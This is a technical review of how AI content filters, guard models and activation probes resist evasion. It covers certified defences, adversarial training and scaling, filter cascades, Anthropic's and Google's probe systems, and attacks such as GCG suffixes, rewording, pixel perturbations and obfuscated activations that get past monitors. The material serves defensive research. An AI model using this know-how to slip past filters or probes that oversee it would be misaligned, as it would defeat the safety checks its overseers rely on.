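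Erase-and-check takes relatively little computing when it only guards against added endings. Running a 67-million-parameter encoder 21 times takes less computing than running a 7-billion-parameter guard model once. Kumar and colleagues also tried checking a random 30% of the shortened versions. This caught over 90% of attacked prompts in under 0.03 seconds each, but skipping versions gives up the guarantee.

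### Whether a certificate makes a filter secure

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that certified robustness does not yet imply security. Their main objection is that a certificate measures the distance to the nearest input with a different label, whether or not the current label is right. Even a filter that passed everything could certify every message at any radius. Suppose an attacker rewords a harmful message until its embedding lands at (−0.2, 0.2) in the toy filter with w = (3, 4) and b = −2. The logit is −0.6 + 0.8 − 2 = −1.8, so the filter passes the message, and the margin is 0.36. The operator can then prove that the message will keep the label "harmless" under any shift shorter than 0.36.

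They also warn that certificates can help attackers by revealing where a search would fail, and they advise showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model. Attackers may also use a different kind of change from the one the certificate measures. For a 224-by-224 colour image, a certified radius of 0.5 covers changing one value by half the brightness range, but guarantees nothing if every value changes by more than 0.33/255 of that range. The guarantee usually doesn't cover rotating the picture.

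One reply is that a partial guarantee is better than none. Cullen and colleagues accept this, but they expect people to read "guarantee" as a general promise and neglect other defences, which would make certificates "security theater". Another reply is that the research is for specialists who understand its limits. Cullen and colleagues answer that non-specialists will eventually rely on these systems and may overestimate them. Both concerns are about how people describe and use certificates, so stating clearly what each certificate covers would largely address them.

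The objection about wrong labels is harder to dismiss. It is decisive for a certificate attached to an incoming message, because nobody knows that message's true label, but it doesn't apply to a test set of prompts already known to be harmful. On such a test set, the 92% that Kumar and colleagues report is a true lower bound on the share caught, whatever tokens an attacker adds within the limit. An operator can report that lower bound next to the upper bound from the strongest known attack.

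For content filters, the larger problem is that attackers can go outside the certified set. Erase-and-check helps only if the attacker left the words of the original request intact and the filter flags that request. The best embedding-based classifier in the earlier rewording tests caught 34.9% of the harmful prompts. Adding erase-and-check would guarantee that it still catches at least 34.9% when an attacker adds tokens, but not that it catches any of the other 65.1%.

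## How robustness changes with model size and training compute

A larger classifier isn't reliably harder to evade than a smaller one unless its developers train it on attacked examples. That training has worked on text classifiers at every size researchers have tried, from 7.6 million parameters to over 11 billion. But in nearly all of these experiments, researchers trained every layer, so nobody knows how much robustness a classifier loses when its encoder is frozen.

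### Three kinds of saving

An embedding-based classifier can use less compute because its encoder is small, its encoder is frozen, or its head is simple. These choices reduce compute at different stages and may affect robustness differently.

Freezing an encoder mainly saves compute in training. *Separating Representation from Reconstruction Enables Scalable Text Encoders* (2026) reports that fitting and testing linear and nearest-neighbour classifiers on a frozen encoder with 250 million parameters took less than five minutes on one graphics processor for a whole collection of standard language tasks. Freezing doesn't reduce the compute needed to embed each message, as using a smaller encoder does, although several classifier heads can share one embedding.

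Using a simple head saves almost no compute. Logistic regression on a 384-number embedding takes 384 multiplications, while even a small encoder needs hundreds of millions of operations for a short message. The head also seems to matter least for robustness. In the rewording tests, a small neural network caught only about two percentage points more of the harmful prompts than logistic regression. The most robust text classifiers described below also have simple heads, but their underlying models were trained to resist attacks.

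### What size does on its own

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025, first posted in 2024) is the most thorough test of how size affects robustness. They used Pythia, a family of language models trained on the same text. They replaced each model's final layer with a classification head and fine-tuned the whole model on 20,000 examples. The resulting classifiers had between 7.6 million and 11.6 billion parameters.

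Two of the six tasks were standard ones, detecting spam e-mails and judging whether film reviews were positive. Two involved choosing the more helpful or the more harmless of two conversations. The last two were simple puzzles about whether two passwords matched and which of two words was longer.

The attacks added a short run of meaningless tokens to the end of each text. The strongest attack, called GCG, uses the classifier's gradients to choose the tokens. These endings rarely change the correct answer, which makes them better suited to this kind of research than synonym swaps. Howe and colleagues designed the two puzzles so that the added tokens could not change the answer, and they checked samples by hand in the other tasks. However, the results don't cover attacks that reword the text.

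Larger models were often more robust, but not on every task. On film reviews, GCG succeeded almost 100% of the time against the smallest model and less than 20% against the largest. On spam, the attack succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. On the word-length puzzle, size made no difference. Howe and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5, a newer family, and found that size helped somewhat on film reviews and harmlessness but not on spam.

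Accuracy on ordinary text indicated little about robustness. The smallest Pythia model classified at least 98.0% of ordinary e-mails correctly, and the largest at least 99.0%. Of the six tasks, the harmlessness task is the closest to content filtering by subject, but no model reached 75% accuracy on it even without an attack, so the spam task is probably the better guide.

### What adversarial training adds

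Howe and colleagues then trained the classifiers on attacked text. In each round, they attacked 200 examples, added the results to a pool and trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and the ordinary data. On several tasks, the attack success rate fell from above 90% to below 20% within five rounds. Further rounds brought the rate below 5% for models of every size. Accuracy on ordinary text usually stayed the same or improved, whereas hardening an image encoder usually lowers its accuracy on ordinary images.

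Small models can become robust to an attack they have trained on. They needed more training rounds than large models but less total compute, because each round used much less.

Small models were robust to a narrower range of attacks than large ones. When the attacker inserted tokens nine tenths of the way through the text instead of at the end, large models kept most of their protection. Small models improved more slowly with training, and some stopped improving. No model reliably resisted tokens inserted at the start of the text. An operator with a small encoder would have to train it on more kinds of attack, and would still be exposed to the kinds left out.

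### How the cost grows with size

*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) estimates how much adversarial training a classifier needs from the published data from these experiments. Canale publicly registered the method and decision rule before looking at the results, which makes it harder to pick a favourable analysis afterwards.

The main analysis covers spam classifiers of eight sizes, from 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters, with two training runs for each. It measures the compute each run used, including the search for attacks, to bring GCG's success rate down to 10% or less. The rate also had to stay there at the next check, and accuracy on ordinary e-mails had to remain within two percentage points of its starting value. All 16 runs met these conditions.

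The compute needed grows in proportion to N^0.60, where N is the number of parameters, with a 95% interval of 0.42 to 0.78 for the exponent. A model ten times as large therefore requires about four times as much compute, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 6 times.

All Pythia models were trained on the same amount of text, so the compute used for their original training grows in proportion to N. Adversarial training compute therefore falls as a share of original training compute, from about 0.3% for the smallest classifier to 0.03% for the largest.

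The share is higher for small models, but the amount is still tiny. Training the smallest classifier's base model took about 1.4 × 10^19 operations by the usual approximation, and 0.3% of that is 4 × 10^16. A processor doing 10^14 useful operations a second would finish in about seven minutes, although such a small model would probably use the processor less efficiently. The same calculation gives about four hours for the largest classifier. Lack of compute is therefore unlikely to stop an operator from hardening a small text filter.

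The exponent is less certain than its interval suggests. To use similar compute at each size, Howe and colleagues trained the smallest models for 60 rounds and the largest for 5, and strengthened the attacks more slowly for the small ones. Canale notes that this probably inflated the small models' figures and made the exponent look lower than it is. The four smallest models were trained for the same number of rounds, but the exponent estimated from them alone is 0.25, with an interval from −0.37 to 0.87, which is too wide to confirm or rule out this bias. On the other three tasks Canale analysed, the exponent was between 0.35 and 0.49.

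### Why training against a weak attack fell short

Howe and colleagues also trained classifiers against a much weaker attack, which tries random tokens until it succeeds or runs out of attempts. In Canale's analysis, no classifier trained this way reached the 10% target against GCG, at any size or on any of the four tasks. GCG's lowest success rates were between 15% and 35%.

A simple calculation suggests why. Suppose that after some training, only one in a million possible endings still fools the classifier on a given e-mail. The random attack made at most 2,048 attempts per example in training, so it would find such an ending at most about 0.2% of the time. Nearly all the new training examples would then contain endings that the classifier already handles, so it would learn little more from them. GCG doesn't have to find the rare endings by chance, because it uses gradients that point towards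 them.

Random noise failed for the same reason when researchers used it to harden image classifiers. Howe and colleagues suggest that the small models gained something from random endings because they learned a simple rule for spotting odd text. Large models gained less, perhaps because they already had such a rule. An operator who trains a filter on easily generated typos or random insertions should therefore test it against a stronger attack before relying on it.

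### The attacker's compute and the defender's

Attacks also improve with more compute. Howe and colleagues measured how much compute an attacker needs per message to maintain a 2% success rate as the defender uses more compute for adversarial training. When the defender doubled its compute, the attacker needed less than twice as much as before. For example, if the attacker's compute grew as the 0.7th power of the defender's, doubling the defender's compute would multiply the attacker's by about 1.6 (2^0.7).

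They conclude that the attacker has the advantage at every model size they studied, but that this advantage shrinks as models grow, so defenders of very large models might eventually overtake attackers. That would be little help to anyone who uses a small filter to keep costs down.

But the comparison is between how fast the attacker's and defender's compute grow, not which is larger. The defender trains the model once, while the attacker spends compute on every message. On spam, an attack using a millionth of the model's original training compute succeeded about 50% of the time before adversarial training. After adversarial training that used a hundred-thousandth of the original compute, the same attack succeeded less than 10% of the time. An attacker who sends many messages and doesn't mind which get through would then need more than ten attempts per success, which together would use at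 least as much compute as all of the defender's extra training.

The compute needed for these attacks is given as a share of the model's original training compute, so it is small for small models. For a model with 100 million parameters, a millionth of the training compute is about 1.8 × 10^14 operations, which the processor in the earlier example performs in roughly two seconds. Having to make ten or twenty such attempts wouldn't deter an attacker who has a copy of the filter.

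### Costly attacks and cheap ones

Increasing a model's size protects it much more against attacks that need a lot of compute than against attacks that need little. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi et al., 2026) measured the compute an attacker needs to make a chat model answer half of a set of harmful requests. Between the 0.5-billion-parameter and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, the compute needed rose 20-fold for GCG but only 2.8-fold for an attack that wraps each request in a ready-made template.

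Much of the 20-fold rise in compute may come simply from running a larger model. GCG has to run the target model many times at each step, and the larger model has about 15 times as many parameters. Ehghaghi and colleagues want to know how much compute an attack takes, so it makes sense for them to include this. But the figure doesn't show that the larger model was 20 times as hard to fool, and it doesn't measure how well the model understands harmful requests.

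An attacker who tests messages against a live content filter uses the operator's processors, so a larger filter raises the operator's computing costs for each attempt but not the attacker's. A larger filter raises the attacker's computing costs only if the attacker runs a copy of it.

The study tested chat models, not filters, but rewording, like a template, needs little compute and no gradients. The result is therefore consistent with the small gap between embedding-based classifiers and Llama Guard 3 on reworded prompts. An operator who moves to a larger model mainly to stop rewording may get much less protection than tests with gradient-based attacks suggest.

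### Image classifiers of different kinds

*UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known comparison for images, but it is easy to misread. It tested attacks on seven classifiers of unsafe images. One, NudeNet, was a fairly small network trained from scratch on 160,000 labelled images. Four used CLIP embeddings. The other two, LLaVA and InstructBLIP, were vision-language models with about 7 billion parameters that output their classifications as text.

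The attacks could change each pixel value by at most 1% of the brightness range. The table shows the share of correctly classified photographs that each classifier still got right under attack. It covers both safe and unsafe photographs, so some errors are false alarms rather than evasions.

| Classifier | Random noise | One-step attack | Average of four tests | Most damaging attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
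| NudeNet | 100% | 10.5% | 29.9% | 0.0% |
| Four CLIP-based classifiers | 99.9–100% | 49.7–70.7% | 41.3–50.7% | 0.0–0.2% |
| InstructBLIP | 99.5% | 62.1% | 56.3% | 16.3% |
| LLaVA | 94.5% | 78.4% | 72.5% | 45.8% |

Against the attack that worked best, the CLIP-based classifiers did no better than the small network, and all were practically useless. Qu and colleagues conclude that building on a large pretrained model makes a classifier more robust, but they rank the classifiers by their average across attacks. That average includes random noise, which hardly affected any of them, and a real attacker would use whichever attack works best.

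The vision-language models seem more robust, but the attacks on them may have been too weak. An attack with up to 100 steps lowered LLaVA's accuracy only to 71.2%, while a different method lowered it to 45.8%, so the first attack missed many errors it could have caused. LLaVA also receives its images through CLIP, and Schlarmann and colleagues made it produce the output they chose on every image with changes of a similar size. A better attack would probably have brought its accuracy here much closer to zero.

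Large guard models for images can also fail. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) cites a test of Meta's Llama Guard 3 Vision in which changing pixel values by at most 8/255 raised the share of harmful content the model misclassified from 21% to 70%.

*Old Tricks, New Models*, a newer comparison, tested three commercial services on 1,000 images from a pornography dataset, using simple changes that need no knowledge of the target. OpenAI describes its service as built on GPT-4o, a large general-purpose model, while Amazon and Google don't disclose enough about theirs to compare them. The most effective fixed colour change got 8.1% of flagged images past OpenAI's service, 6.3% past Google's and 44.0% past Amazon's. Google's service also did better than OpenAI's on the other two fixed changes.

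This is weak evidence about size, since none of the three companies has disclosed how large its model is. The researchers also used different thresholds for different services, counting an image as flagged if Amazon's returned any warning label but requiring a rating of at least "likely" from Google's. Still, the results don't support the idea that a service built on a large general model is automatically the hardest to evade.

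### Wrong labels are a different problem

Some papers use "robust" for a property unrelated to evasion. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) presents LeanGuard, a text filter built on an encoder with 395 million parameters. Its three linear heads detect harmful requests, harmful replies and refusals. Na fine-tuned the whole encoder on about 127,000 examples.

LeanGuard matched much larger guard models that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. Its average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 83.0, compared with 82.1 for one such model with about a billion parameters. When Na deliberately corrupted 30% of the training labels, LeanGuard's score fell only to 80.6. This result is useful because both people and models make mistakes when labeling training data.

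But a classifier can tolerate wrong labels and still be easy to evade. Suppose that a message with a given embedding has a probability p of being harmful, and that someone flips each training label at random with probability η. The probability that its training label reads "harmful" is then

(1 − η)p + η(1 − p) = η + (1 − 2η)p.

If each training label is flipped with probability η = 0.3, an input whose true probability of being harmful is p gets labeled harmful with probability 0.3 + 0.4p. This is above one half exactly when p is, so with enough data, the best boundary between harmful and harmless is the same as with perfect labels. Inputs are also the same distance from that boundary, so an attacker can use the same edits to cross it. Random label errors largely cancel out, but an attacker chooses inputs that the classifier gets wrong.

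Na didn't attack LeanGuard, so its resistance to evasion is unknown. Na also didn't train the reasoning model on corrupted labels, only LeanGuard and a smaller model without reasoning. The smaller model's score fell almost twice as fast as LeanGuard's.

Another of Na's results is more relevant to filtering. With thresholds set to flag 1% of harmless inputs, LeanGuard caught 44.8% of harmful ones and the reasoning model caught 10.1%. The reasoning model gave nearly every input a score close to 0 or 1, so its scores did little to rank the doubtful cases. A small filter can thus be the better choice at a strict threshold, but LeanGuard still missed more than half of the harmful inputs, even without an attacker trying to evade it.

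### What freezing might cost

Na and Howe et al. fine-tuned whole models, so their results apply to small encoders with simple heads when training can change every layer. UnsafeBench includes frozen encoders, but its classifiers differ in design and training data as well as size. Qu et al. trained two classifiers on the same images, a linear head on CLIP and a lightly fine-tuned LLaVA, but attacked only LLaVA, so their results don't compare the robustness of the two.

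Two studies of images offer partial evidence. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers* (2026) compares two ways of making an image classifier robust. Adversarial training of the whole classifier, with labels, gave the best accuracy on the task it was trained for, with or without an attack, but the encoder's accuracy on unaltered images dropped severely when it was reused for other tasks. Training only the encoder, without labels, improved robustness on other datasets as well. TeCoA and FARE differed in much the same way on CLIP. The comparison doesn't measure the effect of freezing the encoder, because both methods changed it.

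The other study concerns heads on frozen features from diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise. Earlier researchers reported 46.0% robust accuracy for one such head, close to what adversarial training achieves. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) points out that the classifier adds random noise to each input, which can mislead an attack that doesn't account for it. A simple test that averages over the noise could reduce the figure to 17.3%. The paper also tested a linear head with the noise held fixed and found that the frozen features still needed robust training to be competitive. If the encoder has already been trained this way, a head can inherit much of its robustness, as Croce and colleagues found with hardened CLIP encoders.

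Freezing the encoder also saves much less compute when the operator uses adversarial training. Normally, the operator embeds each training text once and stores the result. Attacked texts are new, so the encoder has to process them and every candidate the attack tried along the way. In the experiments by Howe and colleagues, GCG compared 128 candidates at each step, with at least 8 steps for each of 200 texts. This takes over 200,000 passes through the model per round, while updating the weights on 1,000 examples takes about as much compute as 3,000 passes. Reusing calculations for the unchanged part of each text speeds up the search, but it probably still takes several times as much compute as the update. Freezing the encoder would save only part of the compute used for the update.

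An experiment to isolate the three savings would vary one thing at a time.

| Comparison, with everything else equal | What it would measure |
|---|---|
| Frozen or fine-tuned encoder | The effect of freezing |
| Five encoder sizes from one family | The effect of size |
| Logistic regression or a shallow network | The effect of the head |
| Ordinary or attacked training examples | The effect of adversarial training |

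This gives 2 × 5 × 2 × 2 = 40 classifiers, or 120 if each is trained three times. Pythia would be a convenient family because all its models were trained on the same text, although a family of sentence encoders would be closer to real filters. Every classifier should be trained on the same labelled harmful and harmless messages and use a threshold that flags 1% of ordinary harmless traffic. A few extra runs could use an encoder that is hardened without labels and then frozen, since an operator could do this once and use the same encoder for several heads.

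The experiment should test each classifier against an attack prepared specifically for it, with equal compute for every classifier, and against a set of rewordings that people have checked are still harmful. Neither the attacks nor the rewordings should too closely resemble the attacks used in training. The experiment should also include attacks prepared on the public encoder alone. These may work better against a frozen copy of the encoder than against a fine-tuned one, so omitting them could make freezing look safer than it is.

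The most informative result would be the robustness gap between frozen and fine-tuned classifiers after adversarial training. If the gap were small, operators could keep their frozen encoders and retrain only the heads. If it were large but shrank as encoders grew, operators could use a bigger frozen encoder instead of fine-tuning, though it would need more compute per message. If it stayed large at every size, the frozen features would be limiting robustness, and operators would have to change the encoder.

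## Cheap classifiers as the first stage of a larger system

A lightweight classifier can serve as the first stage of a cascade. It screens every message and passes the suspicious ones to a slower, more accurate classifier, which decides what to block. Anthropic's newest cascade costs about a fortieth as much as running one of its larger classifiers on every message. The design's weakness is that a message that evades the first classifier never reaches the second.

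The first stages in the systems below are activation probes, not embedding-based classifiers, but the arithmetic is the same for both.

### What a cascade catches and costs

Suppose the first stage catches 90% of harmful messages and the second catches 95%. If their errors are independent, the cascade catches 0.90 × 0.95 = 85.5%, which is less than either stage alone. If their errors are related, the cascade's rate can range from 85%, when the two stages miss entirely different messages, to 90%, when the first stage also misses everything the second misses. Improving the second stage cannot raise the rate above 90%.

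The alternative is to run both classifiers on every message and block whatever either one flags. If their errors are independent, this catches 1 − 0.10 × 0.05 = 99.5% of harmful messages, but it also produces false alarms from both classifiers. The table assumes that the first classifier flags 5% of harmless messages and the second flags 1%, again independently, on a service with 999,000 harmless messages a day. The first classifier takes 1 unit of compute per message and the second takes 100.

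| | Cascade | Both on everything |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful messages caught | 85.5% | 99.5% |
| Harmless messages blocked | 0.05%, or 500 a day | 5.95%, or 59,400 a day |
| Cost per message | 6 | 101 |

*Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues) calculates the cascade's compute as that of the first stage plus f times that of the second, where f is the share of harmless messages that the first stage passes on. Harmful messages are too rare to affect the total. The estimate of 500 false alarms is probably too low, because two classifiers tend to wrongly flag the same unusual but harmless messages. If the first stage flagged every harmless message that the second flags, the cascade would block 1% of harmless messages, or 9,990 a day.

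An operator with two classifiers can average their scores and apply one threshold, which is less crude than blocking a message when either classifier flags it. Suppose each classifier's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for harmless messages and on 3 for harmful ones. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, each classifier alone catches 75% of harmful messages. If their errors are independent, the average of the two scores catches 97% at the same false-alarm rate. Averaging doesn't help if the two classifiers always give the same score.

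The same example shows why a weak classifier can still make a good first stage. If it is allowed to flag 10% of harmless messages instead of 1%, it catches 96% of harmful ones instead of 75%. Blocking 10% of harmless messages would be unacceptable, but sending them for a second check only uses more compute.

None of these figures accounts for an attacker. The better embedding-based classifier caught only about 35% of reworded prompts. If rewording cuts the first stage's catch rate to 35%, the whole cascade catches at most 35%. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warn that even a slightly weaker first stage could give attackers a significant advantage.

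An operator could reduce the problem by also sending a random 1% of unflagged messages to the second stage, which would add about 1 unit to the cost in the example. If the second stage still catches 95% of what it receives, and someone sends 100 messages that all evade the first stage, there is about a 60% chance that at least one is caught. One caught message might be enough to close the account, but nearly all the messages would already have got through.

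### Constitutional Classifiers++

Anthropic trains its Constitutional Classifiers on synthetic conversations generated from a "constitution", a written list of what a chatbot may and may not help with. The versions discussed here cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first generation cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%, but increased compute by 23.7%.

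In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (January 2026), Cunningham, Wei and colleagues described how they arrived at a system that needs less compute. The older design had one classifier for prompts and another for replies, and it missed attacks in which neither looked harmful alone. They replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which judges the reply as the model writes it, together with the prompt. This was harder to evade but used 50% more compute. They then put a classifier that used about a third as much compute in front of it, and finally replaced that first-stage classifier with a linear activation probe.

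| System | Compute, older design = 100 | Serious vulnerabilities found per million attempts | Refusals on production traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe first | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The compute formula explains most of the last saving. In the first cascade, the small classifier used a third as much compute as the large one and passed on about 10% of traffic, so the total was 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of the large classifier's compute. The first stage accounted for more than three quarters of that total. The probe uses almost no compute and passes on about 5.5% of traffic, so the total falls to roughly 0.055, an eightfold reduction.

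A probe takes little compute because the protected model has already computed its input. At two operations per parameter, a linear probe on every layer of a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer needs 2 × 46 × 4,096, or about 377,000, operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion. An embedding-based classifier with a 67-million-parameter encoder needs about 134 million, which is about 60 times less than the large classifier but over 350 times more than the probe.

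In the final system, the second stage doesn't discard the probe's score. For each exchange passed on, the deciding logit is

0.55 × the probe's logit + 0.45 × the classifier's logit.

If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −1, the result is 1.10 − 0.45 = 0.65, so a positive probe score can outweigh a negative classifier score. Out of a million exchanges, the system sends about 55,000 to the second stage and refuses about 500.

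### Training a probe to flag harm as it appears

The probe scores every token while the model is writing, but each training label covers a whole exchange. A harmful exchange may open with several harmless sentences, and ordinary training would push the probe to flag those too.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues made two changes to prevent this. They average the logits of the latest 16 tokens, so that one odd token can't trigger a flag. They also weight each position t by its averaged logit z̄ₜ:

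L = Σ wₜ · ℓ(y, σ(z̄ₜ)), with wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ/τ) / Σₖ exp(z̄ₖ/τ).

Here y is the label, ℓ is the usual loss for a yes-or-no prediction, and τ, which they set to 1, controls how strongly the highest scores dominate.

If an exchange has averaged logits of −3, −2 and 4 at three positions, the last position gets 99.7% of the weight. If the exchange is harmful, the loss is only 0.03, compared with 1.73 under equal weights, because the probe flagged the last position and calling the opening harmless adds almost nothing to the loss. If the exchange is harmless, the loss is 4.0 instead of 1.4. This higher loss for a false flag suits a system where one such flag cuts off the whole reply.

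The researchers tested the probe on about 7,000 recorded exchanges from people paid to attack earlier systems, none of whom had contributed training data. They set every classifier's threshold to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. The probe let through about 1.4% of the attacks, fewer than the small classifier from the first cascade and almost as few as the larger one. But it flagged harmless scientific requests more often.

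Averaging the probe's logit with the larger classifier's gave the best result. The probe's scores correlated less with the larger classifier's than the two text classifiers' scores did with each other, so its errors were closer to the independent errors in the bell-curve example. The researchers chose the mixing weight using the test attacks, which slightly inflates the result, but equal weights did nearly as well.

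### How much the live attacks prove

Recorded attacks can't adapt to a new defence, so the test with live attackers matters more. Over an estimated 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts, participants found one serious vulnerability in the final system. A vulnerability counted as serious if an attack got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. Nobody found an attack that worked on all eight.

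One discovery is too few to rank the systems by robustness. If attempts were independent, a system only as robust as the two-classifier cascade would have at most one discovery in 198,000 attempts about half the time, and a system only as robust as the oldest design would about 12% of the time. The results are good evidence that the probe greatly reduced the system's compute without an obvious loss of robustness, but weak evidence that it made the system more robust.

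Whether testing finds an attack also depends on the testers. Nobody in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the two-classifier cascade, but outside experts did, using automated tools and substantial effort.

Anthropic describes the final refusal rate of 0.05% as an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%. Compared with the older design in the table, which had a rate of 0.073%, the drop is about a third. The two intermediate systems had lower refusal rates than the final one.

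### Gemini probes and unfamiliar inputs

In January 2026, Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind also published their work on probes, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. They trained probes to recognise prompts that ask Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. Their cascade passes a prompt if the probe's score is below a lower threshold, flags it if the score is above an upper threshold, and sends anything in between to a language model.

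Sending about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error rate than using either the probe or Flash alone. The probe and the language model therefore complement each other, although the error bars overlap at most settings. The advantage over a plain cascade is that obvious attacks don't have to go to the language model. But a harmful prompt that the probe scores below the lower threshold still gets through without the language model checking it.

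The probes were much less reliable on inputs unlike their training data. The table shows the share of attacks that each classifier missed. The researchers selected the rolling probe for further tests.

| Type of attack | Linear probe, averaged over tokens | Attention probe | Rolling probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash as classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short prompts | 13.7% | 10.0% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Very long prompts | 99.1% | 87.9% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
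| Conversations of several turns | 63.3% | 35.9% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks | 70.5% | 2.4% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Requests disguised by another model | 47.6% | 43.4% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The linear probe fails on long prompts because it averages over all the tokens, which dilutes a harmful request. Pooling can do the same in an embedding. The rolling probe computes a weighted average within each window of 10 tokens and uses the highest one, so harmless text elsewhere in the prompt can't dilute the request.

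Taking a maximum gives long harmless prompts more chances to trigger a false alarm. The rolling probe flagged 1.2% of these prompts, while a simpler probe that also used a maximum flagged 13.6%. Training an attention probe directly on long prompts also worked, but took 22 times as much compute.

Better architecture did little to help probes detect disguised requests. The rolling probe missed twice as many of them as Flash did, and Kramár and colleagues say that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of attacks that adapt to the defence. An operator who uses such a probe as a first stage should therefore set the lower threshold using both disguised and undisguised attacks, because a threshold that passes 95% of undisguised attacks to the second stage may pass a far smaller share of disguised ones.

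### A probe for cyber misuse by agents

In November 2026, Alfano, Stein and colleagues at Reflection AI reported in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* that a probe with no second stage beat language-model classifiers. They built it for Beam, the company's model, which can work as an agent over long sessions. The probe has about 350,000 parameters and includes a small recurrent network, which carries information forward from earlier tokens.

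The probe was trained on over a million labelled chunks of sessions, each containing one request, action or explanation. With thresholds set to flag at most 5% of harmless validation sessions, it caught 93.1% of harmful test chunks. Kimi K3, a general-purpose language model prompted with the same policy, caught 72.7%.

The comparison favours the probe because a language model produced both the training and test labels through a longer series of questions. The probe learned from a million examples labelled this way, while Kimi K3 had one prompt. On single requests from a separate benchmark, by contrast, all three language models tested ranked requests better than the probe when false alarms had to stay below 10%. The probe caught 67.6% of harmful requests and flagged 2.0% of harmless ones, while Kimi K3 caught 57.6% and flagged 0.13%.

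Alfano and colleagues also replayed attacks that had already worked on Beam. The share of all attempts that succeeded without being flagged fell from 8.27% to 0.56%. But the attacker had received no feedback from the probe, and at least one recorded attack still succeeded without being flagged for 16 of the 88 harmful goals, down from 77. Someone who can try many attacks for the same goal would therefore have a better chance of success than 0.56%.

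The study also measured how a probe that requires almost no extra computation affects performance on real hardware. With 64 simultaneous users, running the probe on the same four processors as Beam reduced output by 4.8% and raised the median wait for the first token from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Moving the probe to a fifth processor cut the output loss to 0.6%, but output per processor was then about 20% lower than with no probe.

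### Is a probe harder to evade than a separate encoder?

Anthropic argues that its probes are "harder to fool" because an attacker can manipulate a model's output more easily than its internal representations. A harmful request is useless to an attacker unless the protected model understands it well enough to answer. An attacker facing a separate encoder can therefore look for wording that the encoder misinterprets but the model understands. A probe uses the model's own activations, so the attacker has to produce activations that the probe classifies as harmless but that still lead the model to a harmful answer.

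This works only if the model's activations represent the harmful meaning whenever it gives useful help, and if the probe relies on that representation rather than on features that often accompany it. Suppose the toy filter's two coordinates are activations, and the model uses only the second to interpret the request. An attacker who leaves the second unchanged has to lower the first by 0.93 to cross the boundary, compared with 0.56 for the shortest shift when both can change. Evasion is harder but still possible, unless the probe puts no weight on the first coordinate.

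Several results support the argument. *Activation Monitoring*, a 2024 workshop paper, reports that activation monitors were more robust than text classifiers at every level of attacker access it tested. Kramár and colleagues cite work by Youstra and colleagues (2025) in which probes resisted encoded requests better than language-model classifiers did. The argument should apply best to encoded requests, since the protected model has to decode the text to answer them. In the rewording tests, a probe also ranked persuasively framed requests better than an embedding head trained on the same examples did.

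*Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* provides the strongest evidence against this approach. With full access to the model and the probe, the paper's attacks cut the share of harmful inputs detected from 100% to 0%, while 90% of the jailbreaks still worked. The model could evidently act on a request without producing the activations that the probe had learned to recognise. But on a harder task, writing database queries, evading the monitors made the model perform worse.

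Evading a text classifier can similarly make the model's answers worse. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues measured two attacks that got past their older classifiers. On difficult science questions, one lowered the model's accuracy from 74% to 32% and the other lowered it to 49%. The need to keep a request understandable therefore also limits attacks on separate classifiers, and a probe can only tighten that limit.

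Even accidental changes to a message can make a probe miss content that the model still interprets correctly. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B for the capital of "Crance". The output said that the capital of France is Paris, but the typo had rotated the activations at the end of the message by 44 degrees. About three ordinary typing errors per message cut a linear probe's catch rate from 97.4% to 85.4% at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Replacing the linear head with a small network didn't help.

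Reading the probe at a different position improved detection of malicious prompts with typos. A typo's effect on the activations falls below 15% of its initial size within about ten tokens. David and colleagues appended a fixed text of about 30 tokens, read the probe at its end and removed the text before the model replied. The catch rate with typos rose to 98.7%. Much of the weakness therefore came from reading one token close to the errors, which is easier to fix than a missing representation. Unfamiliar datasets remained a larger problem. On these, the improved probe caught only 47.2% of malicious prompts at the same false-alarm rate, even without typos.

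A probe's advantage may also come mostly from the size of the model behind it. *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (Oldfield, Im and colleagues, 2026) compared monitors that used a model's original activations with monitors that used activations from the same model rereading an altered transcript. The original activations improved AUROC by at most 0.014 over the best alternative, so a capable model could recover most of the useful information by rereading the text. The monitors had to predict whether a hint or a planted instruction had changed the model's answer, so the result may not hold for harmful requests. It suggests that a large separate model might do as well, but not that a small encoder would.

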